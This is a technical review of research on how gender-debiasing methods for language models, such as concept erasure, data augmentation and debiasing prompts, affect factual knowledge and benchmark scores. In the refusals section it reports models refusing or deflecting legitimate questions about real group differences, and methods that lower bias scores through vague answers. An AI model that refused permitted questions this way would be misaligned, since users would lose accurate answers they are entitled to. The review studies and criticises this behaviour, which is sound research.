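An experiment in *LEACE* suggests that the damage from removing a concept depends on the method as well as the concept. The experiment removed information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA 7B. With LEACE, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. With SAL, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations within the representation, it rose to 3.24, more than twice the increase. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

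### When a second signal survives

Limisiewicz and colleagues extend the problem to two concepts, the stereotype $Z_b$ and factual gender $Z_f$. Their dual-debiasing theorem gives two conditions under which erasing $Z_b$ leaves $\text{Cov}(X, Z_f)$ unchanged. $Z_b$ and $Z_f$ must be conditionally independent given $X$, meaning that once $X$ is known, the stereotype gives no further information about factual gender. They must also correlate with $X$ through orthogonal subspaces, which are sets of directions at right angles to each other.

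The second condition does all the work. Let $v = W\,\text{Cov}(X, Z_f)$ be the whitened direction for factual gender. The edit changes it to

$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u,$$

so $v$ stays the same exactly when $v \cdot u = 0$, whether or not the signals are conditionally independent.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) points out that the right angle has to hold after whitening. The published proof of the dual-debiasing theorem treats whitening as a rotation, which would preserve right angles, but whitening also stretches the data. For example, if two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, the lines along two perpendicular covariance directions can end up only 53 degrees apart after whitening.

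Here is an example with two whitened coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The stereotype varies only with $x_1$, so LEACE sets $x_1$ to zero.

| | Directions at right angles | Directions 45 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype covariance | (0.5, 0) → (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) → (0, 0) |
| Factual covariance | (0, 0.5) → (0, 0.5) | (0.354, 0.354) → (0, 0.354) |
| Length of the factual covariance | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.354 |

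The factual signal loses a share $\cos^2\theta$ of its squared length, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, so at 45 degrees it loses half.

The edit can do more damage because the rest of the model was trained on the unedited representation. Suppose a later layer reads factual gender from $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the best direction before the edit. After the edit, the covariance of that reading with factual gender falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

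Erasing a gender direction harms abilities unrelated to gender far less than it harms knowledge of facts about gender. In a representation of 4,096 numbers, the size used in Llama 3 8B, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so erasing one removes only about 0.02% of the other's squared length on average. Removing hundreds of directions is riskier, because the expected loss to an unrelated signal grows with the number removed.

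### How a threshold decides what to keep

In a real model, the two signals are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions, because both help predict the same pronouns and the model learned them from texts where they often occur together. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore give up the guarantee in 2DAMA, their method for protecting factual gender, and use a threshold instead.

2DAMA uses 2,409 prompts about 219 occupations with no factual gender, and 286 prompts about 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", to calculate how the representation varies with stereotypical and factual gender. Singular value decomposition then splits the result into perpendicular dimensions, each of which carries some stereotype covariance and some factual covariance. 2DAMA keeps a dimension if the stereotype part is less than $t$ times the factual part, and erases it otherwise. The paper's main text words this rule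 confusingly, but a figure caption and the results fit this reading. Because $t$ is set at 0.05, a dimension is kept only if its factual part is more than 20 times as large as its stereotype part.

The table shows four of the 12 layers they edited in Llama 2 13B.

| Layer | Dimensions erased | Dimensions kept | Stereotype covariance erased | Factual covariance erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 712 | 12 | 99.6% | 69.4% |
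| 28 | 782 | 22 | 99.0% | 62.4% |
| 32 | 387 | 16 | 99.2% | 57.0% |
| 36 | 406 | 20 | 98.9% | 54.0% |

2DAMA is designed to preserve factual gender information, but across all 12 layers it erased about 99% of the stereotype covariance and 54% to 69% of the factual covariance.

These figures probably overstate the unavoidable overlap. With $t$ set to 0.05, 2DAMA erases a dimension even if its factual covariance is ten times its stereotype covariance. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose a low threshold because their priority was reducing bias, and a higher one would keep more of both signals. The signals are also partly separable, because factual gender is strong in a few dimensions while the stereotype is spread thinly over hundreds. In layer 26, the 12 dimensions kept out of 724 hold 31% of the factual covariance but only 0.4% of the stereotype covariance.

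Erasing the covariance also does not fully remove the bias from the model's behaviour. After the 2DAMA edit, stereotypes still had about half their original effect on the model's choice of pronoun. The edit changes only the feed-forward part of 12 of the model's 40 layers, so the information can reach the output by other routes.

### Swapping words without regard to context

Counterfactual data augmentation doesn't use the model's internal representations, but it has a similar problem. Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences in which "she" gets pregnant. Augmentation adds 100 in which "he" gets pregnant, so the best prediction for the pronoun becomes 50% for each. The same happens with "is a nurse". The method treats the fact and the stereotype alike because both appear in the data as a word that occurs more often with one pronoun.

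Swapping gendered words preserves some facts about gender. "The king said he was tired" becomes "The queen said she was tired", and the noun and pronoun still agree. But swapping can distort facts that depend on words outside the swap list, such as "pregnant", "prostate" or a first name. The exception that Lu and colleagues make for named people protects only the facts that depend on first names.

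Swaps that produce a wrong sentence are fairly rare. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that 22 of the 500 swapped sentences checked (4.4%) were wrong. Most had a mismatched pronoun, as in a sentence that calls the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia "she".

Zakizadeh and colleagues found that BERT's score on gender-specific sentences fell by 24 points after augmentation. False biological statements can't explain most of this loss. Only 70 of the 984 sentences have a biological clue, so getting all of those wrong would lower the score by at most 7 points. Mismatched names and the extra training may each explain some of the rest.

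### Shared circuits

Veloso and Schütze used circuits to look for the overlap inside Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. A circuit is a small part of a model's network that can do a particular task almost as well as the whole network. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges are the connections between them.

To find a circuit, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in the gender of the subject, and scored each edge by how much it contributed to the difference in the model's answers. The score of an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is a product of two factors:

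$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \Delta_u \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5}{5}.$$

The first factor, $\Delta_u$, is the difference in $u$'s output between the two prompts. The second is the average of the $g_k$, which measure how strongly the model's loss responds to a small change at $v$ at five points between the altered prompt and the original. An edge scores highly if $u$'s output differs greatly between the prompts and the loss is sensitive to that difference at $v$.

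Veloso and Schütze then kept the 10,000 highest-scoring edges, then the top 20,000, and so on, until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's original performance with every other edge disabled. This share is called faithfulness. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains less than 1% of the edges in either model.

They compared the circuits using two measures. Intersection over union is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 10,000 edges each with 6,000 in common would score 6,000/14,000, or 0.43. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit found for one task performs on another.

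Both measures showed a large overlap between stereotypical and factual tasks. Veloso and Schütze took the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotyped subject such as "nurse" and ran it on the task of predicting gender from a pronoun such as "she". It reached a faithfulness of 1.0, which means it matched the full performance of the original model. It also did better than the circuit they had found for the pronoun task, which was possible because each circuit only had to reach 80% faithfulness on its own task.

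The design of the prompt pairs may exaggerate the overlap. Each altered prompt replaces the subject of a stereotypical prompt with a word of the opposite gender, such as "woman" for a stereotypically male subject. The pair therefore contrasts a stereotype with a fact, so an edge that carries only factual gender could score highly in the stereotype circuit.

Both tasks also produce the same kind of answer, so their circuits could share the parts that produce it even if they detect gender separately. One neuron at the end of Olmo fits this explanation. It ranks highly for predicting pronouns from both stereotyped and factually gendered subjects, and its output lowers the probability of "she", "her" and "woman". Disabling it would therefore affect both kinds of prompt.

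Two signals may be separable even if the overlap between their circuits is real. Each edge carries a vector, so two signals can pass along it in perpendicular directions. Disabling the edge removes both signals, but editing one direction may leave the other signal intact. The overlap is therefore strong evidence against switching off whole components, but much weaker evidence against more precise methods. In the same study, disabling only the neurons specific to stereotypes hardly changed the model's answers, which is consistent with this.

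### An earlier study of where the changes fall

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used causal mediation analysis to study debiased versions of GPT-2. They compared a prompt such as "The engineer said that" with "The woman said that", and defined $y$ as the probability of "she" divided by that of "he". The total effect is

$$\frac{y(\text{woman})}{y(\text{engineer})} - 1.$$

The method measures how much of this effect passes through a given neuron by setting that neuron to the value it would have if the prompt had contained "woman" and holding the rest of the model constant.

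The average total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 after data augmentation and to 1.86 after dropout debiasing. The most influential neurons were concentrated in the first two layers, counting the word embeddings as a layer, and these layers also changed most after debiasing and fine-tuning. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that gender bias may originate there. But the two prompts differ in a single word, and that word enters the model at the earliest layers, so a large effect there is unsurprising.

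The measure also combines stereotypes and facts about gender in one number. Suppose $y$ is 4 for "woman" and 0.25 for "engineer", which gives a total effect of 15. The effect falls to 7 if debiasing doubles the value for "engineer" to 0.5, which makes the model less stereotyped, but also if it halves the value for "woman" to 2, in which case the model loses factual information about gender. Fine-tuning GPT-2 to detect toxic comments, without any debiasing, cut the effect to 0.12. Jeoung and Diesner interpret this as a reduction in bias, but the model may have become less responsive to both stereotypical and factual gender.

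### How far better targeting can go

Holstege and colleagues offer the best evidence that a precise edit can separate the signals. Their method, SPLICE, adds to LEACE the requirement that the edit leave the covariance with factual gender unchanged. They applied it to the last layer of three Llama models and measured the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a word's factual rating rises by one unit, for example from neutral to fully male. A factor of 1 would mean no effect.

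| Model | Before | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods reduced the corresponding figure for stereotypes from 3.6–4.0 to 0.79–0.88. They delete the same direction and differ only in how they rearrange what remains, but they affect factual gender very differently. In the Llama 2 models, even plain LEACE kept most of the factual gender information.

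In the two-coordinate example, where the directions are 45 degrees apart, SPLICE turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, x_2)$. The factual covariance stays at (0.354, 0.354), but both coordinates now contain only $x_2$, the same information that LEACE left. SPLICE amplifies this remaining information and puts it where the rest of the model uses it, but doesn't recover what was lost. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after LEACE as after SPLICE. SPLICE can still help a language model because researchers don't normally refit its last layer after the edit.

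Because of this amplification, SPLICE moves the data more than LEACE does. In the example, the mean squared distance is twice as large, and it would be 33 times as large if the directions were only 10 degrees apart. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort representations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

Linear methods also face an unavoidable limit when the two signals are associated, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves for any pair of two-valued labels. Suppose that 80% of the people in stereotypically female jobs are women, compared with 30% in other jobs. Take a linear score that averages 1 for women and 0 for men, whatever their job. It will average 0.8 for the stereotypically female jobs and 0.3 for the others, so it still reveals the stereotype. Full erasure requires these two averages to be equal. The edit must therefore either stop the score from distinguishing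 women from men or make it depend on the job among people of the same gender.

The second outcome may explain why the stereotype figures for the Llama models ended up below 1. Among words with the same factual gender, a stereotype now made the matching pronoun slightly less likely.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes the weaker goal of removing the unwanted signal only within each group. For gender, this would mean equalising the averages for different jobs among women and, separately, among men. A model could still infer that a woman is more likely than a man to be a nurse, but her job would no longer affect its estimate of her gender. On chest X-rays, this approach recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. The paper's tests used only images, so the effect on a language model's use of factual gender is unknown.

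## Debiasing prompts and questions about real group differences

A debiasing prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can't erase facts from the model, but it can change which facts the model states. Prompting did little damage in the pronoun tests. When Qin and colleagues asked Qwen for unbiased answers, the model followed "his" and "her" slightly better than before. Prompting does more damage on questions about whole groups, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation or whether a law treats men and women differently.

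Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, study difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently when that is correct. One of their examples is the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They reviewed 37 bias benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as rewarding models that ignore group differences. A method that taught a model to deny real differences would therefore not lower its score on most of these benchmarks.

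### Eight benchmarks about facts and values

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each benchmark, the right answer picks out one group. In the other half, the right answer is that the groups are alike or should be treated alike. Four benchmarks concern facts and four concern values.

| Benchmark | Example question | Basis for the right answer |
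|---|---|---|
| Religion (fact) | Which of two countries had a higher share of Christians in 2010? | Pew Research Center data |
| Occupation (fact) | Which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020? | US labour statistics |
| Law (fact) | To which group may a synagogue restrict its search for an executive director? | US law at the end of 2024 |
| Asylum (fact) | Which religious group from Mexico has the better case for asylum in the US? | A dataset on discrimination against religious minorities |
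| Assumptions, adapted from BBQ (value) | Which of two assumptions about a pair of people would do more harm? | Assumptions that fit a stereotype are more harmful |
| Offensive phrases (value) | Which of two phrases is more harmful? | Offence is worse when it reinforces a stereotype about a marginalised group |
| Affirmative action (value) | Should there be more effort to recruit Black or White Americans as management analysts? | Affirmative action is needed to correct past discrimination |
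| Cultural appropriation (value) | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize? | Exploiting another culture for material gain is harmful |

One occupation question asks whether White or Black people were overrepresented among social and human service assistants by more than 10%, compared with their share of the whole workforce, and the right answer is Black people. A matching question offers White and Asian people, and the right answer is neither. On affirmative action, the benchmark's preferred answer is extra effort for Black Americans among management analysts, a well-paid job in which they are underrepresented. For travel clerks, a lower-paid job in which neither group is especially underrepresented, the preferred answer is no extra effort.

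Some of the benchmarks have fewer independent questions than their size suggests. The law benchmark has 66 scenarios for each half, and Wang and colleagues reworded each scenario about 15 times to reach 1,000 questions. If a model treats all the versions of a scenario alike, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 6 points, not the 1.5 points that 1,000 separate questions would give. Wang and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios.

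Two scores summarise the answers. Among the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, let $A$ be the number of answers that name the right group, $B$ the number that name the wrong group, and $C$ the number that report no difference. Among the 1,000 where they don't, let $D$ and $E$ count the answers that name either group, and $F$ the correct answers of no difference. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}.$$

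DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) falls when the model also names a group where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores one third on both. Here is an invented model before and after a debiasing prompt:

| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D+E$ | $F$ | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 600 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 850 | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 600/750 = 0.80 |
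| With the prompt | 300 | 50 | 650 | 30 | 970 | 300/1,000 = 0.30 | 300/330 = 0.91 |

The prompt has made this model less likely to name any group. It now misses twice as many real differences as it finds, yet its CtxtAware score has improved.

### Four debiasing prompts

Wang and colleagues took four debiasing prompts from earlier research and tried them on three of their larger models. Three are short requests to be as unbiased and objective as possible, to answer again with the bias removed, or to make sure the answer doesn't rely on stereotypes. The fourth is a long warning that it is illegal to consider protected characteristics, with an instruction to answer as if the question had never mentioned them.

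DiffAware fell in nearly every case, much more on value questions than on factual ones. But some correct factual answers also changed. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, when prompted to be fair, that neither women nor men were.

The long prompt is an odd test of factual knowledge. A model can't say which of two racial groups is overrepresented if it disregards race, so a wrong answer may just mean that it followed the instruction. The short prompts don't have this problem because they ask for unbiased answers, and a correct statistic about women's employment isn't biased.

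Asylum was the exception to the general fall. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the prompts may have led models to grant one group a claim to asylum instead of denying it to both. On the other benchmarks, treating the groups alike usually looks like the safe answer, but on asylum it means saying that neither group has a good case. If they are right, the prompts push models towards whatever answer seems kindest, which is often but not always equal treatment.

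They also tried three prompts with the opposite aim, such as one stating that fair treatment doesn't always mean identical treatment. These raised DiffAware on the value questions and barely changed it on the factual ones, but generally lowered CtxtAware. Both kinds of prompt seem to change how readily a model names a group more than how well it judges when to do so.

The scores combine questions about gender, race, religion and other characteristics, so they don't show how large the loss is for gender alone. The benchmarks also leave out medicine, where differences between the sexes matter in many ordinary questions.

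### Difference awareness and MMLU

Across ten models from five families, those with higher MMLU scores tended to have higher CtxtAware scores, but DiffAware scores did not correlate with MMLU scores. Existing fairness benchmarks were also a poor guide to performance on the new ones. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on the existing benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones.

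MMLU is therefore a poor guide for choosing between models on difference awareness. But with only ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

The comparison is also only indirect evidence about how well MMLU detects the effects of debiasing, because it compares different models, not the same model with and without a prompt. But few MMLU questions ask about group differences, so a prompt that made a model deny those differences could leave its overall score almost unchanged.

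### Factual errors and disputed values

If a prompt makes a model give a wrong employment statistic, the model has become less accurate, whatever one thinks about fairness. On the value questions, whether a change is harmful depends on one's norms. Someone who opposes affirmative action could see a shift from "Black Americans" to "no additional effort" as an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore state the norm behind each value benchmark. They also advise against averaging the eight scores and suggest using only the benchmarks relevant to one's purpose.

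Colour-blind treatment, which ignores race and similar characteristics, has serious arguments in its favour. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) point out that some information makes decisions worse. An employer who doesn't know a candidate's race or gender can't be swayed by it, even unconsciously. They cite the blindfolded figure of Justice and the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose fair rules without knowing their own place in society. Wang and colleagues also appeal to Rawls, but to his principle that inequalities should be arranged to benefit the least advantaged.

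Equal treatment is also easier to check in practice, because a tester can swap the group in a question and see whether the answer changes. Allowing different treatment where it is justified relies on the model to recognise those cases, and Wang and colleagues accept that a model that gets them wrong discriminates unfairly. US law generally prohibits discrimination by race or sex, with exceptions, and they note that recent legal trends have moved further towards colour-blindness. They argue that colour-blindness ignores the effects of past discrimination, so present inequalities can look like natural differences between groups.

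The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about how to treat people. Someone who thinks the draft should apply equally to women still needs a model to give correct answers about who is subject to it now. Factual errors are therefore a drawback of debiasing on either view.

Facts and values aren't always easy to separate, however. In the asylum benchmark, a religious group has a reasonable case if its government imposes at least two of 36 listed forms of discrimination at the most severe level. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but a real claim would depend on the person and on how the law is applied. Factual answers can also go out of date, as those in the law benchmark will when the law changes.

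### Do models lack the ability?

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues dispute the idea that models with low scores can't recognise relevant differences. They propose that these models replace a hard question with an easier one. To answer well, a model must decide whether a group difference matters and then what follows from it. When it has to do both at once, it may fall back on treating everyone the same. They call this "fairness heuristic substitution", after research on similar shortcuts in human judgement.

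Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a two-stage prompt. In the first stage, the model receives two principles from Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about helping the least advantaged, and selects the one that applies. In the second, it answers the question. They tested this on the four value benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. The two-stage prompt gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark when compared with the original question and three other kinds of prompt.

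The experiment also repeats the test of debiasing prompts on newer models. One prompt, worded the same as one of the earlier prompts, asked for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes. It lowered DiffAware in 37 of the 40 combinations. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna on affirmative action, in percent, show what each prompt changed. The third row is calculated from the others.

| GPT-5.6 Luna | No extra prompt | Request for an unbiased answer | Two-stage prompt |
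|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAware | 76.8 | 4.8 | 89.7 |
| CtxtAware | 58.0 | 100.0 | 51.1 |
| Correct where no group needs extra effort | 44.0 | 100.0 | 14.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.4 | 52.4 | 51.9 |

After the request for an unbiased answer, Luna almost always replied that neither group needed extra effort. After the two-stage prompt, it nearly always named a group, including in 86% of the cases where it shouldn't have. Both prompts lowered overall accuracy, in opposite ways. A control that merely repeated the question gave a DiffAware score of about 63%, so asking twice explains only a small part of the fall to 4.8%. (The paper labels its prompts inconsistently, but the accuracy figures make it possible to match them.)

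Someone who rejects affirmative action would score the same answers very differently, and the prompt asking for an unbiased answer would look like a clear success. If "no effort is needed" were always counted as correct, Luna's accuracy would be at most 34% without that prompt and between 50% and 98% with it.

The remedy also looks less effective in the full two-stage results than in the DiffAware scores alone. The two-stage prompt had higher overall accuracy than the original question in 18 of 20 combinations on the two benchmarks about harmful assumptions and phrases, but in only 9 of 20 on those about affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models often named a group where equal treatment was right, and that the shortcut had moved to the first stage instead of disappearing. Luna, for example, chose the principle of helping the least advantaged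 for 97% of the affirmative action questions, though it was correct for only half of them.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found a similar imbalance when they asked Llama 3 8B only whether a question required recognising group differences. It answered yes for 88.6% of prompts, when about half warranted it. So the same kind of model can choose answers that deny group differences, yet answer yes too often when asked whether those differences matter.

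Models do much better on some questions when they don't have to decide which principle applies. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct principle, all ten models answered the affirmative action questions more accurately than with the plain question, and Luna's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 85.9%. On the questions about harmful assumptions and phrases, supplying the correct principle instead of the wrong one made little difference.

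They also looked for the shortcut inside seven open models. They inserted either principle into the prompt and identified the neurons whose activity changed most. Disabling 100 of the neurons associated with group differences in each layer lowered the relevant score by 14.2 points on average, compared with 1.4 for random neurons. When given the plain question, six of the seven models had more activity in the equal-treatment neurons than in the group-difference neurons in over 70% of scenarios, which fits the idea of a default towards equality. But the inserted prompts differed only in the name of the principle, so some of the neurons may respond to that word rather than the idea behind it.

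The reply implies that a fall in DiffAware need not mean a model lacks the relevant information, since another prompt can often restore the correct answer. But the answer is still wrong for anyone using the model with the debiasing prompt. The reply also doesn't cover the factual benchmarks, which Zhang and colleagues excluded because a wrong answer there could come from missing knowledge.

### Refusals and vague answers

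Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to measure refusals, because a model can avoid the subject more easily when a question is open-ended. Wang and colleagues excluded refusals and unreadable answers from their scores, and report that all ten models rarely gave either.

Pan and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education. It refused to answer 34.3% of them and dealt appropriately with group differences in only 39.8%. Training it on a larger model's explanations of when such differences matter cut refusals to 3.0% and raised appropriate answers to 77.5%. They attribute the original refusals to safety training, which aims to prevent harmful answers in general. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to avoid legitimate questions about groups, but not that a debiasing prompt has this effect.

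Their attempt to fix the problem also supports the cautious side of the fairness debate. As the model became more accurate, its explanations became more harmful in 435 of 1,624 test cases. In one example, a Catholic diocese wants a Catholic to direct its religious education. The trained model correctly accepts the preference but adds that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations reduced the 435 cases to 119.

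Raj and colleagues provide more direct evidence about debiasing. They taught models five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice, and scores on their general reasoning tests mostly held up. But in a test where Llama 3.1 8B had to continue sentences about different groups, the two versions that reduced harmful content most also had high scores for refusing or deflecting. One used an instruction in the prompt, and the other combined training with a request to revise the first answer. Refusing improves the harm score because a refusal contains no stereotype.

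That test had only 50 answers per method, and another language model judged them. In a larger test of 6,000 continuations per method, none of the prompt-based versions refused. So these instructions don't always cause refusals, and whether they do may depend heavily on the kind of text the model has to produce.

Raj and colleagues suspect that some competing methods got low bias scores by making answers vague. Those methods lost much more reasoning accuracy than their own. A similar problem could affect their own results. With a worked example in the prompt, two Llama models had bias scores of exactly zero on both halves of BBQ, the same scores a model would get by always answering "unknown".

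### Instructions to ignore race and gender

Debiasing prompts can also fail in decisions where people agree that race and gender should be ignored. Christian and Mazor gave a model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They wrote versions of each for men and women of four racial groups, 520 prompts in all, plus a version that mentioned no race or gender. The last version shows what the model decides without this information, so they could measure how far each instruction moved the model from that answer.

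They measured the distance in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. These are the average distances from the truly blind answer, so lower is better:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
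| Use only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blind answers, the ones they gave without knowing the person's race and gender. But most instructions also reduced the average gap between groups, and the last one left no statistically detectable gap. An evaluation that compared only group averages would have shown an improvement and missed the shift in individual decisions. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men of all four racial groups, but it favoured women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender.

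Some of the added distance was a general shift towards "yes", which changes decisions but isn't discrimination. Large distances in logits can also matter less than they seem. A model that goes from 99% to 99.99% certain of "yes" moves by 4.6 logits without changing its answer.

Removing the person's race or gender from the question before the model made its decision was more reliable. Christian and Mazor let each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself. When the copy received a correctly edited question, the models mostly adopted its answer and came closer to the blind decision than they did with no instruction. When the models could choose whether to consult the copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen sometimes left the person's gender in the question it sent.

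## Studies that report little or no loss

Researchers who test a debiased model on a general benchmark usually find that its score hardly changes. These results are good evidence that debiasing need not damage a model broadly. They are weaker evidence about gender-related items, because a model could do much worse on those items without a detectable change in its score on most of these benchmarks.

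### Fine-tuning and relearning

In the best-known study of this kind, Meade and colleagues used four methods to reduce gender bias in BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then fine-tuned every model on the nine GLUE tasks. For 14 of the 16 debiased models, the GLUE average stayed within 1.5 points of the original model's. The other two, the dropout versions of ALBERT and RoBERTa, lost 5.7 and 2.1 points respectively.

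Meade and colleagues suggest two reasons. Debiasing may not damage a model's representations badly enough to matter, and fine-tuning may help the model relearn whatever a task requires. They did not test this hypothesis, but their figures for GPT-2 fit it. Only the last column of the table involves fine-tuning on the tasks.

| GPT-2 with | Perplexity (lower is better) | StereoSet language modelling score | GLUE average |
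|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 30.2 | 91.0 | 73.0 |
| Data augmentation | 35.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 |
| Dropout | 37.4 | 90.4 | 73.2 |
| Nullspace projection | 42.5 | 91.6 | 73.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.5 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity but lowered its GLUE score by only 0.4 points. Fine-tuning may have restored the information the model lost, or the GLUE tasks may not require that information, since choosing between two or three labels is easier than predicting the next word. To find out, one could freeze the debiased model and train only a small classifier on top of it. If the GLUE score then fell, fine-tuning had probably restored the lost information.

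If relearning is the explanation, it protects only models that someone fine-tunes after debiasing. Most people now use a chat model as it comes, so any ability it lost stays lost. For those models the perplexity column is the more relevant one, and four of the five methods that Meade and colleagues tried on GPT-2 raised perplexity by 17% or more. (The fifth, Self-Debias, raised it by 6%.)

The GLUE averages are also noisier than they look. After nullspace projection, BERT's average fell by 1.0 point, all of it because of WNLI. The WNLI score dropped from 43.7% to 32.9%, a difference of about 8 of the 71 development questions, while the average of the other eight tasks rose by 0.2. ALBERT's large loss after dropout came mostly from CoLA, where its score fell from 55.5 to 12.4, possibly because some of the three training runs failed.

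WNLI is the GLUE task closest to gender, because it tests what a pronoun refers to. But a model can score 56.3% by always giving the more common answer, and BERT scored well below that before any debiasing. It had not learned the task, so its WNLI score can't show whether debiasing made it worse at interpreting pronouns.

### Recent null and mixed results

HEIMAT is a debiasing method from August 2026, presented in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. It first prompts a model with sentences such as one about a young woman who often appears in a hospital, to find out what the model associates with her. It then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and trains the model to make the same predictions for every prompt in a set. BERT's stereotype score for gender on StereoSet fell from 60.3 to 52.7, close to the ideal of 50. The GLUE averages barely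 moved, except for a gain in ALBERT:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.24 | 79.09 |
| ALBERT | 78.42 | 79.67 |
| TinyBERT | 76.28 | 76.25 |
| GPT-2 | 73.21 | 72.68 |
| Llama 2 (not fine-tuned on the tasks) | 52.31 | 52.00 |

A single WNLI answer changes a nine-task average by 0.16 points, more than BERT's whole loss. WNLI also accounts for ALBERT's gain. ALBERT's average on the other eight tasks fell by 0.3.

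The Llama 2 result matters more, because no fine-tuning on the tasks could have repaired the damage. However, Llama 2 was poor at several of the tasks to begin with. It scored 58.6% on QNLI, where guessing gives about 50%, and a model can't lose much of an ability it hardly has. On MNLI, where it scored 88.8%, debiasing cost it 2.5 points, and gains on four other tasks partly hid this in the average. (The nine scores after debiasing actually average 52.11, not 52.00.)

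The most careful null result comes from Saito and colleagues' October 2026 study of diffusion language models. They debiased each of three models (LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream) in eight ways and compared every version with its original using a paired cluster bootstrap. They redrew the test questions at random 5,000 times, keeping each question's answers from before and after debiasing together, and counted a change as significant if the middle 95% of the resulting differences excluded zero. Each model had at least one debiased version with no significant loss on GSM8K, IFEval or MMLU.

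The eight ways combine two kinds of training with three optional penalties. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the right answer to each BBQ question. Self-distillation has the model write out an answer, then trains it to predict early on what the original model would predict once more of the text was filled in. These are the changes in accuracy without any penalty, in points:

| Model and training | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
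|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, supervised | −0.3 | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| LLaDA, self-distillation | −3.6 | −2.5 | +3.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5, supervised | +0.9 | +2.0 | +7.7 |
| LLaDA-1.5, self-distillation | −4.1 | −0.2 | +2.7 |
| Dream, supervised | +3.2 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Dream, self-distillation | −7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 |

All the drops of 3 points or more are significant. Of the 24 versions, 14 had a significant loss on at least one benchmark, including every self-distilled version, which lost on GSM8K. Saito and colleagues are right that a model can be debiased without a measurable general loss, but the result depends heavily on the training method. They trained each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

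LLaDA's gain of 8 points on MMLU amounts to about 1,120 more correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reply with only an option number, so much of the gain may come from a better answer format rather than greater knowledge. A gain this large would easily hide a loss on a few hundred questions about gender. Two of the penalties also push "he", "she" and "him" towards equal probability in ambiguous questions about gender, but none of the three benchmarks tests whether the model still predicts "he" after "king".

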